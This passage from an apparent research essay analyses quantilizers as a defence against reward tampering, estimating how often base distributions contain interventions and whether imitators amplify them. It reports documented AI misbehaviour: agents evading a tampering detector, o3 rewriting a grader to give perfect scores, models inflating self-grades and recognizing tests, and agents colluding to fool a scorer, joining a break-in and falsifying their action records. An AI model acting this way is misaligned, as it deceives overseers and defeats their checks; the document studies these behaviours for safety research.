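Uesato and colleagues turned decoupling into a practical algorithm for neural networks. Tampering can have lasting effects in their setting, since moving one of the two blocks falsifies all later feedback. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem as a reason to restrict the kinds of corruption they consider, and assume that tampering adds the same amount to the feedback whatever the agent asks about. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks how much the supervisor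 approves of the other. If the action it carries out adds 10 to the feedback, it does so whichever action the agent asked about, so on average the tampering doesn't make any action look better than the others.

The best version of this agent tampered in 6% of episodes, the same as the agent trained on true rewards, and earned 13.7. The same algorithm without the separate question tampered in 18% of episodes. The supervisor was a neural network already trained on true rewards, so the test assumed accurate approval was available. The theory also does not cover more sophisticated tampering, such as rigging the feedback to favour questions about one particular action.

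The bound *p*/*q* doesn't depend on a tampering detector, which an agent can learn to evade. Another of their agents was penalized for tampering, using a detector that had worked almost perfectly on a standard agent. It learned to nudge the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* relaxes a different set of assumptions. Earlier methods for learning from altered rewards required designers to know the alteration in advance, to have access to clean rewards, or to be sure that the alteration did not change which policy was best. The framework covers a more general class of unknown alterations. Its abstract lists an adversary, sensor error and subjective human feedback as causes, so the problem it addresses is closer to the faulty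 shower sensor than to an agent that learns to break the sensor.

Uesato and colleagues did not include a quantilizer among the agents they compared. Their apple-collecting task would be a good place to test one because it has lasting tampering, an honest agent to serve as the base distribution, and a measured rate at which that agent disturbs its own feedback. Another experiment could test whether quantilizing gives a stronger bound when an agent has some decoupled feedback but not quite enough to identify the true reward, a question the 2017 paper left open.

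## How often would a base distribution contain interventions?

People doing familiar work probably have a low intervention probability *p*, but nobody has measured it precisely enough to justify a small *q*. For language models trained by reinforcement learning, the rates of cheating on graded tasks in published tests range from under 1% to 100%. For any base distribution, *p* also depends on what counts as one action and what the agent can reach.

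### What counts as one action

A base distribution can range over keystrokes, plans or whole policies, and *p* for the same behaviour depends on which of these is drawn. If gardeners put up the card on 1% of mornings, *p* is 1% when one draw is a morning's work. When one draw is a policy for a whole year, *p* is about 97%, assuming mornings are independent.

Dividing work into smaller actions lowers the share of actions that complete an intervention. A programmer who tampers with a test on one day in a million, and types 10,000 keystrokes a day, completes an intervention with about one keystroke in ten billion. This lower rate doesn't by itself make an agent safer, because an agent that chooses individual keystrokes makes 10,000 choices a day, and ordinary keystrokes can add up to an intervention.

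Plans leave out details, so different agents can carry out the same plan differently. A gardener who plans to get the camera's reading above 0.9 will water and prune, whereas a capable agent with the same plan might use the card. Designers can therefore estimate *p* from how often people adopt a plan only if people, or something that acts like them, also carry it out. MIRI notes that a quantilizer's behaviour depends strongly on how its designers specify the base distribution.

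### When access changes

Suppose the camera stands on a tall pole, and gardeners tamper with it on one morning in a million. A 0.01-quantilizer then tampers on at most one morning in ten thousand. If someone leaves a ladder against the pole, and one gardener in a hundred would use it to tamper, the base probability *p* rises to 1% and the quantilizer could tamper with probability 1.

A low average can hide such situations. If the ladder is there on one morning in a thousand, and *p* is negligible on the others, the average *p* is one in 100,000. The bound then allows a risk of one in a thousand, which matches the actual risk, since the agent tampers whenever it finds the ladder. But in a garden where ladders are ten times as common, the risk is one in a hundred.

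*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly argues that an AI with no chance to tamper with its reward during training may still reason about tampering later, and behave very differently once it can.

Some agents have full access to their reward from the start. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), a model writes an answer, grades it, and receives the grade as its reward. It can therefore intervene by writing a single number, and models in the experiments inflated their grades.

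In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark, intending each to work alone. A mistake in the benchmark gave many of them impossible tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to exchange messages and used it to look for ways to fool the automated scorer. About 700 joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that their most common reason was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it.

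Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the break-in, over 90% joined it. At least 20% of the agents whose records METR studied showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% falsified some part of it. These figures don't give *p* for such agents in general, because METR analysed only those that used the message board, a small share of all the agents launched. But they suggest that an intervention can become the usual choice once one agent has found a way to do it and shared it.

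### How many clean draws are enough?

Demski and Garrabrant compare a trusted distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, where a random pick is very likely to be safe. The difficulty is showing that unsafe actions are that rare in the distribution.

If each draw from the base distribution is an intervention with probability *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent draws is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Designers who see no interventions in *n* draws can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that *p* is below about 3/*n*. A quantilizer intervenes with probability at most *p*/*q*, so showing that this probability is below *r* takes about 3/(*r* × *q*) draws without an intervention.

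| Accepted chance of an intervention | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 600 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6 million | 30 million | 300 million |

To bound the risk at one in a thousand when *q* = 0.01, the designers therefore need 300,000 draws without an intervention. Collecting them would take about 820 years of mornings with one gardener, or ten months with a thousand. If one draw is an intervention, the upper limit on *p* rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the designers need about 470,000 draws for the same bound.

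The draws also have to be independent. A thousand gardeners at the same firm may learn the card trick from one another, as the agents on the message board learned theirs, so a year with no cases could be followed by a year with many.

A quantilizer doesn't need to detect interventions when it runs, but measuring *p* does require a detector. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), evaluators looked for cheating in a Claude model's runs by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another language model flag suspicious transcripts for review. The first method found three cases and the second found four, with two in common. If the two methods' misses were unrelated, a standard estimate puts the true number at 4 × 3 / 2 = 6, of which the language model caught two-thirds. With a detector that good, the 300,000 draws needed become 450,000. No number of draws is enough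 if the detector can never recognize the intervention.

Checking a draw usually takes more work than producing it. Designers who plan to use *q* = 0.01 can rank their 300,000 draws by expected reward and check only the top 3,000, because a quantilizer would discard the rest. The result then holds only for the current ranking, which may change as the agent learns.

### Forecasting from smaller samples

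Several groups have tried to estimate rare behaviours without so many draws. A model may answer the same question safely many times and then harmfully once, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the chance of a harmful answer for each of several hundred test questions. They then fit a curve to the ten highest chances and extend it to a much larger number of questions. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

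That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but a quantilizer's designers would need to allow for the error. If *p* is ten times its forecast value, the bound *p*/*q* is also ten times its forecast value. Forecasts for the riskiest question were too low about a third of the time.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They alter a model so that it misbehaves more often, sample from the altered model, and correct for the alteration. If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.001% of the time, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of a case. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting and could estimate probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

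This works well when the altered model misbehaves in the same ways as the original. An intervention that the altered model rarely attempts will probably be missing from the sample, which would make the estimate too low.

Other methods approach a rare event in stages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses stages that each concentrate on the more extreme cases from the stage before. Five stages that each keep a tenth of the cases would reach an event with a probability of one in 100,000. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) shifts sampling towards unfinished answers that look more likely to end in the event. Both methods need some measure of how close a case is to the event, so they suit the behaviours Eshra and colleagues studied, such as excessively long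 answers, better than they suit an agent that either tampers with its grader or doesn't.

Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, compared methods for producing examples of rare behaviour when each response is marked only as showing the behaviour or not. For reference, they drew 50 million short responses from a small language model for each of 20 prompts, which yields about 500 examples of a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 responses. The behaviours were easy to recognize, such as using a profane word. No method was accurate while using little computation. Prompting the model to misbehave took little computation but produced unrepresentative examples, and training it on genuine examples worked better but required finding them first.

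Searching for failures is easier than measuring how often they happen. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding a failure differs from estimating its probability. A tester who tricks an agent into tampering has shown only that *p* is above zero in that situation.

### Why clean tests may not predict deployment

All these estimates apply to the situations that the designers sampled. Jones and colleagues assume that test questions and real questions come from the same distribution. Eshra and colleagues describe the probability of a rare behaviour as a joint property of a model and a distribution of prompts, and found that it varied substantially when they changed either. Angell and colleagues found that even a harmless rewording of a question could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

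Models can also recognize tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. If an agent tampers less when it thinks someone is testing it, a million draws without tampering from obvious tests reveal little about its *p* elsewhere.

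Researchers at OpenAI propose replaying real conversations instead. They take the beginning of a conversation with an older model, have the new model write the next reply, and count how often it misbehaves. Across about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the misbehavior rate after release, and the replayed conversations looked much less like tests.

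In one forecast, Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, a form of reward hacking, in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. If this behavior had been an intervention, designers who accepted a 1% risk would have set *q* at 0.0017 and faced a risk of about 21%. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real software, which they have since reduced. They also acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million.

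### Random actions and human records

Choosing actions uniformly at random makes most interventions extremely unlikely, but it often makes honest success even less likely. If a short command can falsify a grade that honest work could earn only with a long program, random typing produces far more cheats than honest solutions, and no choice of *q* can reverse that.

Recorded human behaviour is more promising. In 2025, METR knew of only one case in which a person paid to attempt its software tasks had cheated in the way that AI models did, although people earned more for higher scores. This is evidence that *p* is low, but METR doesn't give the number of human attempts, and even one case in a thousand would be compatible with a *p* of almost 0.5%. People also had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which METR saw on rare occasions. Without these options, they might try the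 methods the models used.

Records of human behavior also reflect people's incentives and access. To use them as a base distribution, designers need records of people who could have reached the reward equipment and left it alone, because records of gardeners who never had a ladder can't show what gardeners would do with one.

### Language models before and after reinforcement learning

For a language model trained only to predict text, *p* depends on whose work the prompt resembles. The model might continue a careful gardener's diary by describing an honest day's work, and continue a story about a rogue robot by describing a takeover. No study discussed here measures how often such a model tampers with its reward.

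*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) offers the closest comparison. It introduces eight tasks in which a model can score well by doing something its users don't want. In one, the model must summarize several articles, but one file is empty, and the grading program checks only that each answer has the right format. A model cheats if it invents a summary and doesn't report the problem.

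They tested four pairs of models, each consisting of a model before and after reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The later model cheated more in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. Averaged across the pairs, the rate of cheating rose by 301% on coding tasks and 43% on the others. The earlier models, which had already received some training beyond text prediction, also cheated, so removing this reinforcement learning would lower *p* without making it negligible. They cheated less partly because they struggled to get far enough in the more complicated tasks to cheat.

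In 2024, Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious forms of cheating. The models then tampered directly with their own reward in new tasks less than 1% of the time, and retraining didn't eliminate the behaviour. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, count the experiment among the evidence for reward hacking, which they rate "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality of the evidence rather than the likelihood of the behaviour. None of the 19 studies they assessed, which covered models released up to mid-2025, received a high rating for resemblance to real use.

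Later models tampered without such a curriculum. In one of METR's tests, OpenAI's o3 altered the grading program to always give a perfect score. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one collection of software tasks. On a second collection, it cheated more than 43 times as often, which implies a rate of at least 30%, and it cheated in every run of one task. The model could see the whole scoring program in the second collection, which may have made cheating easier, but those tasks were also harder and used different supporting software.

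Instructions had inconsistent effects. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference in METR's test. In *Reproducing METR’s RE-Bench reward hacking results*, o3 cheated in all ten runs of one task, but in three of ten after the experimenter added an instruction about the situation. With only ten runs, the second result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) looks for a tendency behind such behaviour by measuring how much more a model favours a grader's preferences than a user's when the two conflict. After training that rewarded cheating, the gap grew from 29 to 83 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 0 to 7 in Kimi K2.5. The same kind of training can therefore affect models very differently, so designers would have to measure *p* for each one.

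Most of these studies count every kind of cheating on a score, but only some cheating is an intervention in the sense used here. The test tasks also often made cheating unusually easy. For both reasons, the rates may overstate *p*, though undetected cases could make them understate it.

### Which candidates leave room for a useful *q*?

Using a model like o3 as the base distribution leaves very little room for optimization. If 0.7% of its draws are interventions, keeping the risk to at most 1% requires a *q* of at least 0.7, which raises reward by only about half a standard deviation if rewards follow a bell curve. If 30% of its draws are interventions, even *q* = 1, which samples from the model unchanged, exceeds the limit. Reinforcement learning has already moved such a model towards whatever scores well, so quantilizing it selects for reward a second time.

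For recorded human behaviour, a moderate *q* looks achievable on common tasks where an intervention would do limited damage. Limiting the risk to one in a thousand takes 6,000 clean draws at *q* = 0.5, for a gain of about 0.8 standard deviations. At *q* = 0.1, it takes 30,000 clean draws, for a gain of about 1.8 standard deviations. A company with large archives of customer service or programming work might have that many, if it could check them for tampering. A text-prediction model could allow a similar *q* if it imitated people closely enough, including in situations its training data doesn't cover. Designers can also lower *p* for any of these candidates by moving the scoring equipment out of reach.

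For permanent takeovers, counting cases in samples from the base distribution is unlikely to be enough. Even showing that the risk is at most one in a million at *q* = 0.1 would take 30 million draws without a takeover. The better argument is that ordinary gardeners don't know how to seize control of a power grid, so such plans should be almost absent from records of their work. This argument applies to a model of those gardeners only if the model doesn't also draw on skills they lack.

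## Can a learned imitator serve as the base distribution?

Designers will usually have records of what trusted people did, not a distribution they can sample from. They would train an imitator on those records and let the quantilizer sample from its predictions. The quantilizer's bound then depends on how often the imitator would intervene, which may be more often than the people would. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell argue that an ideal imitator must, in unfamiliar situations, assign some probability to behaviour its demonstrators would never show, and that an optimizer can amplify that probability.

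### Close to the imitator, far from the gardeners

Suppose the gardeners would never put up the card. An imitator trained on a hundred mornings of their behavior has too little data to rule out the card, so it gives the card a probability of 1%. A 0.1-quantilizer that samples from the imitator then puts up the card 10% of the time.

| | Tend the garden | Put up the card |
|---|---|---|
| Gardeners (*T*) | 100% | 0% |
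| Imitator (*D*) | 99% | 1% |
| Agent (*S*) | 90% | 10% |

A standard measure of how far the agent departs from the imitator is the KL divergence,

KL(*S* ‖ *D*) = Σ *S*(*a*) log(*S*(*a*) / *D*(*a*)).

Two distributions can both be close to a third even when the KL divergence from one to the other is infinite. Here KL(*S* ‖ *D*) is 0.14 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and KL(*T* ‖ *D*) is 0.01 nats, so the agent and the gardeners are both close to the imitator. But KL(*S* ‖ *T*) is infinite, because the agent sometimes does what the gardeners never do.

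Training makes only KL(*T* ‖ *D*) small. A model trained to predict the gardeners has a high loss when it gives a low probability to something they do, but giving a little probability to things they never do barely raises the loss. The 1% on the card adds 0.01 nats a morning, and one in a million would add a millionth of a nat.

Some other measures of distance are worse. For example, a limit on total variation distance lets an agent move a fixed amount of probability to any action. If the limit were 10 percentage points, the agent could move that much from ordinary work to the card, even if *D* matched the gardeners perfectly. A finite KL limit, like quantilizing, at least rules out anything that has zero probability under *D*.

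### Simplicity as program length

The probability an ideal imitator leaves for an intervention depends on how simple the intervention is to describe, which the paper measures by the length of computer programs. Its imitator considers every program that could predict the gardeners' actions, and gives a program of *n* bits a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ. A program ten bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times its weight. The imitator then multiplies each program's weight by the probability that program gave to what the gardeners actually did, and predicts with the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

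This method is called Solomonoff induction, after Ray Solomonoff, who developed it in the 1960s. No computer can carry it out exactly, but it defines precisely what it means to prefer simple explanations. The complexity of a thing, written *K*, is the length of the shortest program that specifies it.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose a simple event happens for the first time. According to the theorem, some policy then earns almost as much reward as the best possible policy, yet stays close to the imitator for the rest of the agent's run. In symbols, with KL measured in bits,

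KL(π ‖ *D*) < *d* + *K*(*U*) + *K*(*E*) + *K*(*v* × *P*(*h*)).

Here π is the policy, which earns more than the target *v*, and *v* can be any value below the best achievable one. *U* is the function that turns a history into a total reward, *E* is the new event, and *P*(*h*) is the probability that the Bayesian mixture assigned to the history so far. The constant *d* covers the code for a search through plans, some probability calculations and a few "if" statements.

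The proof takes any program that predicts the gardeners well and adds an instruction to predict, after the first snowfall in July, whatever an optimizer of the camera's number would do. The original and altered programs make identical predictions until it snows in July, so records of the gardeners up to then give no evidence for one over the other. The altered program is Δ bits longer, where Δ is the right-hand side of the formula, so its weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.

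Every program has an altered twin like this, so together the twins hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight. When it snows in July, the imitator gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the optimizer gives it. An agent that becomes the optimizer therefore departs from the imitator by at most Δ bits. The argument holds even if the gardeners would never tamper with anything.

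The agent can wait for the event. Copying the imitator exactly until something new occurs uses none of its KL allowance, so the agent can use the whole allowance then. The danger depends on the paper's assumption, taken from the earlier work on interventions, that the only way to secure nearly maximal reward is to take control of it.

The last term in the formula is the hardest to interpret. It can grow as the history gets longer, but it may grow slowly. For example, a history with a trillion bits of surprise has a probability of about 2 to the power of minus a trillion, and specifying the rough size of that number takes only about 40 bits.

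### Why more data barely helps

Observing more mornings teaches the imitator a lot about ordinary mornings, but it affects the bound mainly by leaving fewer simple events that have yet to occur. The paper proves that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

"Step number 10ⁿ" is a new event when it arrives, and describing it takes roughly log₂ *n* bits plus a fixed amount. An agent that has just passed a million steps can wait for step ten million, and one that has just passed a trillion can wait for step ten trillion, which takes only about one more bit to describe. A millionfold increase in experience therefore only about halves the guaranteed weight of the altered programs.

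The proof allows events arbitrarily far in the future, so it overstates the problem for an agent that works for one season and is then switched off. As a practical comparison, the researchers cite self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous training sets.

### What follows for a quantilizer

The theorem concerns agents with a KL limit, and the paper mentions quantilizing only as a closely related approach. Extending the argument to quantilizers is an inference from the proof.

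The bound *p* / *q* still holds, but *p* is now the imitator's probability of intervening. Even if the gardeners' own probability is zero, that puts no upper limit on *p*. If one draw is a plan for the rest of the agent's run, an unprecedented event has just occurred, and the reward-maximizing plan is an intervention, the proof shows that *p* is at least 2^(−Δ). If interventions also rank at the top, the quantilizer's chance of choosing one is at least as high as the table shows.

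| Δ | Imitator's *p* is at least | Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | Quantilizer, *q* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 1 in 32 | 31% | certain |
| 10 bits | 1 in 1,024 | 1% | 10% |
| 20 bits | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 bits | 1 in 10³⁰ | 1 in 10²⁹ | 1 in 10²⁸ |

Nobody has calculated Δ for a realistic agent. If the code for a planner takes a hundred bits or more, the theorem is not a problem for a quantilizer with a moderate *q*, because a *q*-quantilizer departs from *D* by at most log₂(1/*q*) bits in one draw, which is under seven bits at *q* = 0.01. It would still be a serious problem for an agent whose lifetime KL allowance is several hundred bits.

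That is somewhat reassuring, but 2^(−Δ) is only a minimum. *p* could be far larger if the imitator has also learned about tampering from other people's behaviour, or if it predicts badly in the snow. Designers would therefore have to measure the imitator's own rate of tampering in unfamiliar situations, which would require the sampling already described.

The argument doesn't count against pure imitation. Improbable behaviour remains improbable when an imitator only samples from its predictions, so Cohen and Hutter can defend such imitators without contradicting themselves.

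### The silent teacher

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, the researchers trained agents on top of Mixtral-8x7B, a language model that was close to the state of the art at the time. Their results date from 2024. The agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and the unmodified base model wrote the student's. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (short pieces of text).

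The base model also served as the imitator. The researchers built a fixed KL limit for the whole conversation, either 10 or 20 nats, into the agent's network. They had first tried the usual method, a constant penalty per token, but the penalty became too small to matter once an agent found a sufficiently rewarding strategy, and stronger penalties kept the agent from learning anything.

With a KL limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the conversation. Nearly all of the KL divergence came in the first few turns, because after several silences the base model predicted more silence. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent used most of the allowed divergence on the same strategy and had moderate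 success.

GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent in 84.7%. Doubling the length of the conversation halved the allowance of nats per token, but silence was about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A long task thus gives an agent more time to benefit from a switch in behavior that uses the allowance only once.

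The experiment also bears on the gap between imitator and demonstrator. An agent that always did what the base model does once in 22,026 conversations would use exactly 10 nats. The researchers did not count, but they doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who keeps responding with silence to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent diverged more from human conversation than from the base model's imitation of it.

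The agent exploited a crude reward by staying silent, but it did not intervene in the reward process, and nothing it could write would have changed the classifier. Silence was also simple for reasons unrelated to earning nearly maximal reward, so the experiment did not test the claim that policies earning nearly maximal reward have short descriptions. The evidence comes from one base model and seven training runs, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little.

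The allowances were large for a quantilizer. Ten nats corresponds to a *q* of about one in 22,000, and twenty nats to one in 485 million. At *q* = 0.01, a quantilizer departs from its base distribution by at most 4.6 nats, so we can infer little about it from these results.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2025, and none of the later work discussed here repeats its experiment on a newer model. *SAGE* (2026) gives a reason to expect less amplification. It notes that training with a KL penalty raises an answer's probability only in proportion to its starting probability, so the results concentrate on answers that were already likely under the original model.

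The protection this gives depends on the rewards. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026), which calls KL regularization widely used, writes the resulting policy as *D*(*a*) multiplied by exp(*U*(*a*) / β) and rescaled, where β is the weight of the penalty. With β = 0.05, a reward advantage of 0.5 over another action multiplies an action's probability relative to that other action by about 22,000. The paper's *D* is also estimated from recorded behaviour, so the gap between imitator and demonstrator arises there too.

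### An imitator that asks for help

The remedy proposed in the 2024 paper is to replace the imitator's average with a minimum. The idea comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), where the imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible program gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

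Suppose it snows in July and three programs remain plausible.

| | Clear the snow | Go home | Put up the card | Ask a gardener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 60% | 40% | 0% | – |
| Program B | 50% | 50% | 0% | – |
| Program C | 70% | 25% | 5% | – |
| Cautious imitator | 50% | 25% | 0% | 25% |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator that weighted the programs equally would give the card a probability of 1.7%. The cautious one gives it zero, because a single plausible program is enough to rule it out. The paper describes the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

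The imitator ranks programs by current weight to decide which are plausible. It keeps each program whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that program and those ranked above it. If the program that correctly describes the gardeners starts with weight *w*, the chance that it is never dropped is at least 1 − α/*w*. If α is a thousandth of *w*, that chance is at least 99.9%.

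If the true program is on the list, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the gardeners do. Any policy within a given KL distance of the imitator is therefore within the same distance of the gardeners, which solves the problem in the first example.

The same inequality would repair a quantilizer's bound, though this is again an inference. If asking for help counts as one more action in the base distribution, the quantilizer's probability for any other action is at most *D*(*a*) / *q*, which is now at most *T*(*a*) / *q*. The bound on its own interventions therefore uses the gardeners' *p* again, and if they never intervene, neither does the agent. The cap also stops the quantilizer from ignoring the imitator's uncertainty. If the imitator would ask 95% of the time, its other actions total 5%, so a 0.1-quantilizer can take them at most half the time and must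 otherwise ask.

### The cost in human attention

The imitator asks for help less often as it learns. Cohen and colleagues prove that the sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking, taken over unlimited time, has a finite expected value. In their illustration, an imitator learns how a travel agent chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, starting from about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients wanted a recommendation on about three-eighths of the steps, so it asked for help with roughly 4% of the recommendations.

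The proven limit is far weaker than this result. The limit on the expected total is

|*A*| α⁻³ (24/*w* + 12),

where |*A*| is the number of possible actions. In the restaurant example, if all the models start with equal weight, it comes to about 10⁵⁰. A guarantee that large gives designers no idea how much of the gardeners' time they would need.

Commenters on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post announcing the work, asked whether so many questions are unavoidable. One described a case with *N* hypotheses, in which all the wrong ones make the same catastrophic prediction at one unknown moment and individual ones raise false alarms at other times. The imitator then has to ask about every decision, so the number of questions grows as 1/*w*, and *w* could be extremely small for a realistic demonstrator.

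The reply conceded that the proven bound is even worse than that, but called such a case preposterous in the real world. Most wrong hypotheses would fail quickly on ordinary data, since at least half of them would mispredict even a paragraph of text. The important quantity is the weight of the true hypothesis relative to that of the treacherous ones, which predict well until a chosen moment, like the altered programs in the theorem.

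Another commenter sketched a rule that needs fewer questions when the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation. The rule assumes that treacherous hypotheses have a total weight of at most ε and that the true one has at least δ. The imitator acts if the hypotheses supporting one answer outweigh those supporting the other by more than ε, or if no opposing hypothesis is left. Otherwise it asks the demonstrator. This takes about log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions, so the rule helps only if ε/δ is small enough, and one participant thought there was a significant chance that the ratio is 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

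An agent can also ask for help without weighing programs. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) assume instead that an action a mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. They prove that even under this assumption, an agent in general must either ask constantly or face near-certain catastrophe in the worst case. If the mentor's policy also belongs to a class that the designers know in advance and that is learnable in the ordinary sense, their algorithm's rate of asking and its added risk of catastrophe both fall towards zero.

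### The cost in computation

The cautious imitator is also impractical to compute. Restricting it to programs that run in linear time makes it computable in principle, but it would still have to compare an enormous number of them. Its hypotheses must also include the true demonstrator, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) pursues a related idea, a guardrail based on cautious but plausible hypotheses, and also leaves open how to make it practical.

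One shortcut is to train several networks and ask for help when they disagree. If all of them make the same mistake, they agree and the system doesn't ask for help. The 2024 paper expresses reluctance to endorse this method where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover every relevant explanation.

In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured how much of language models' error is revealed by disagreement within an ensemble. The revealed share grows with model size, but part of the error is shared by all the models. Models that share more of their training before they diverge disagree less, so the ensembles that take the least compute, made by finishing one model's training in several ways, are the least informative. In robot control, *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based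 Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) found that for one type of learner, disagreement often stayed below the level meant to signal unfamiliar behaviour.

### Are real networks like ideal Bayesian imitators?

A real network doesn't weigh every computable explanation, so it may give the altered programs much less probability than the theorem requires. Researchers disagree about how closely such networks resemble Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues for the resemblance, while *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues against it.

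*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows that a predictor can be close to the ideal on average and still predict badly in a particular environment. If a predictor's total loss exceeds the ideal by η bits on average, its extra prediction error is of order η when averaged over environments, but it can be of order η/*w* in an environment with a starting weight of *w*. With η = 0.1 and *w* of one in a million, η/*w* is 100,000. The paper gives the example of a predictor that matches the ideal everywhere except after a rare opening sequence, where it guesses at random for a long time.

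This weakens the theorem as a forecast, because the theorem applies in rare situations. But it doesn't make networks safer, because a network with nearly ideal average performance might give an intervention much less or much more probability than 2^(−Δ) when it snows in July.

Parts of the argument don't need an ideal reasoner. Standard language models give every possible next token a probability above zero, so an imitator built from one gives some probability to text its demonstrators would never write. Networks also favour simple functions. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes how this can cause errors in new conditions, as when an image classifier relies on water in the background. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a Bayesian model can help explain a system that only roughly approximates Bayesian inference.

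A further objection is that unfamiliar situations should hamper the optimizer too. If an agent can work out which plan will bring reward during a July snowfall, perhaps an imitator can work out what a normal gardener would do. But the imitator's task may be harder, because a gardener in the snow might reasonably do many different things, while a card on a camera has the same effect in any weather.

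## Does the bound survive many decisions in a row?

The bound holds if the agent draws one policy for a whole task and follows it to the end. It can fail badly if the agent quantilizes again at every step, because each step may multiply the probability of a dangerous sequence by up to 1/*q*. Similar problems arise when designers run many copies of an agent, or when the agent builds or calls on other agents.

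### One draw or many

A policy-level quantilizer ranks policies by the total reward it expects from each and samples one from the top fraction. A policy specifies what to do in every situation, so a single draw doesn't commit the robot gardener to watering in the rain. Carey takes this approach in his three games, where an "action" in his theorems becomes a policy for a complete play and its reward is the total for that play. The general agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* also picks one policy and keeps to it.

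A step-level quantilizer ranks only its possible next actions, samples one from the top fraction, observes the result, and repeats. This is much easier to build than a quantilizer that ranks whole plans, because a robot has far fewer possible next movements than possible sequences of movements over a morning.

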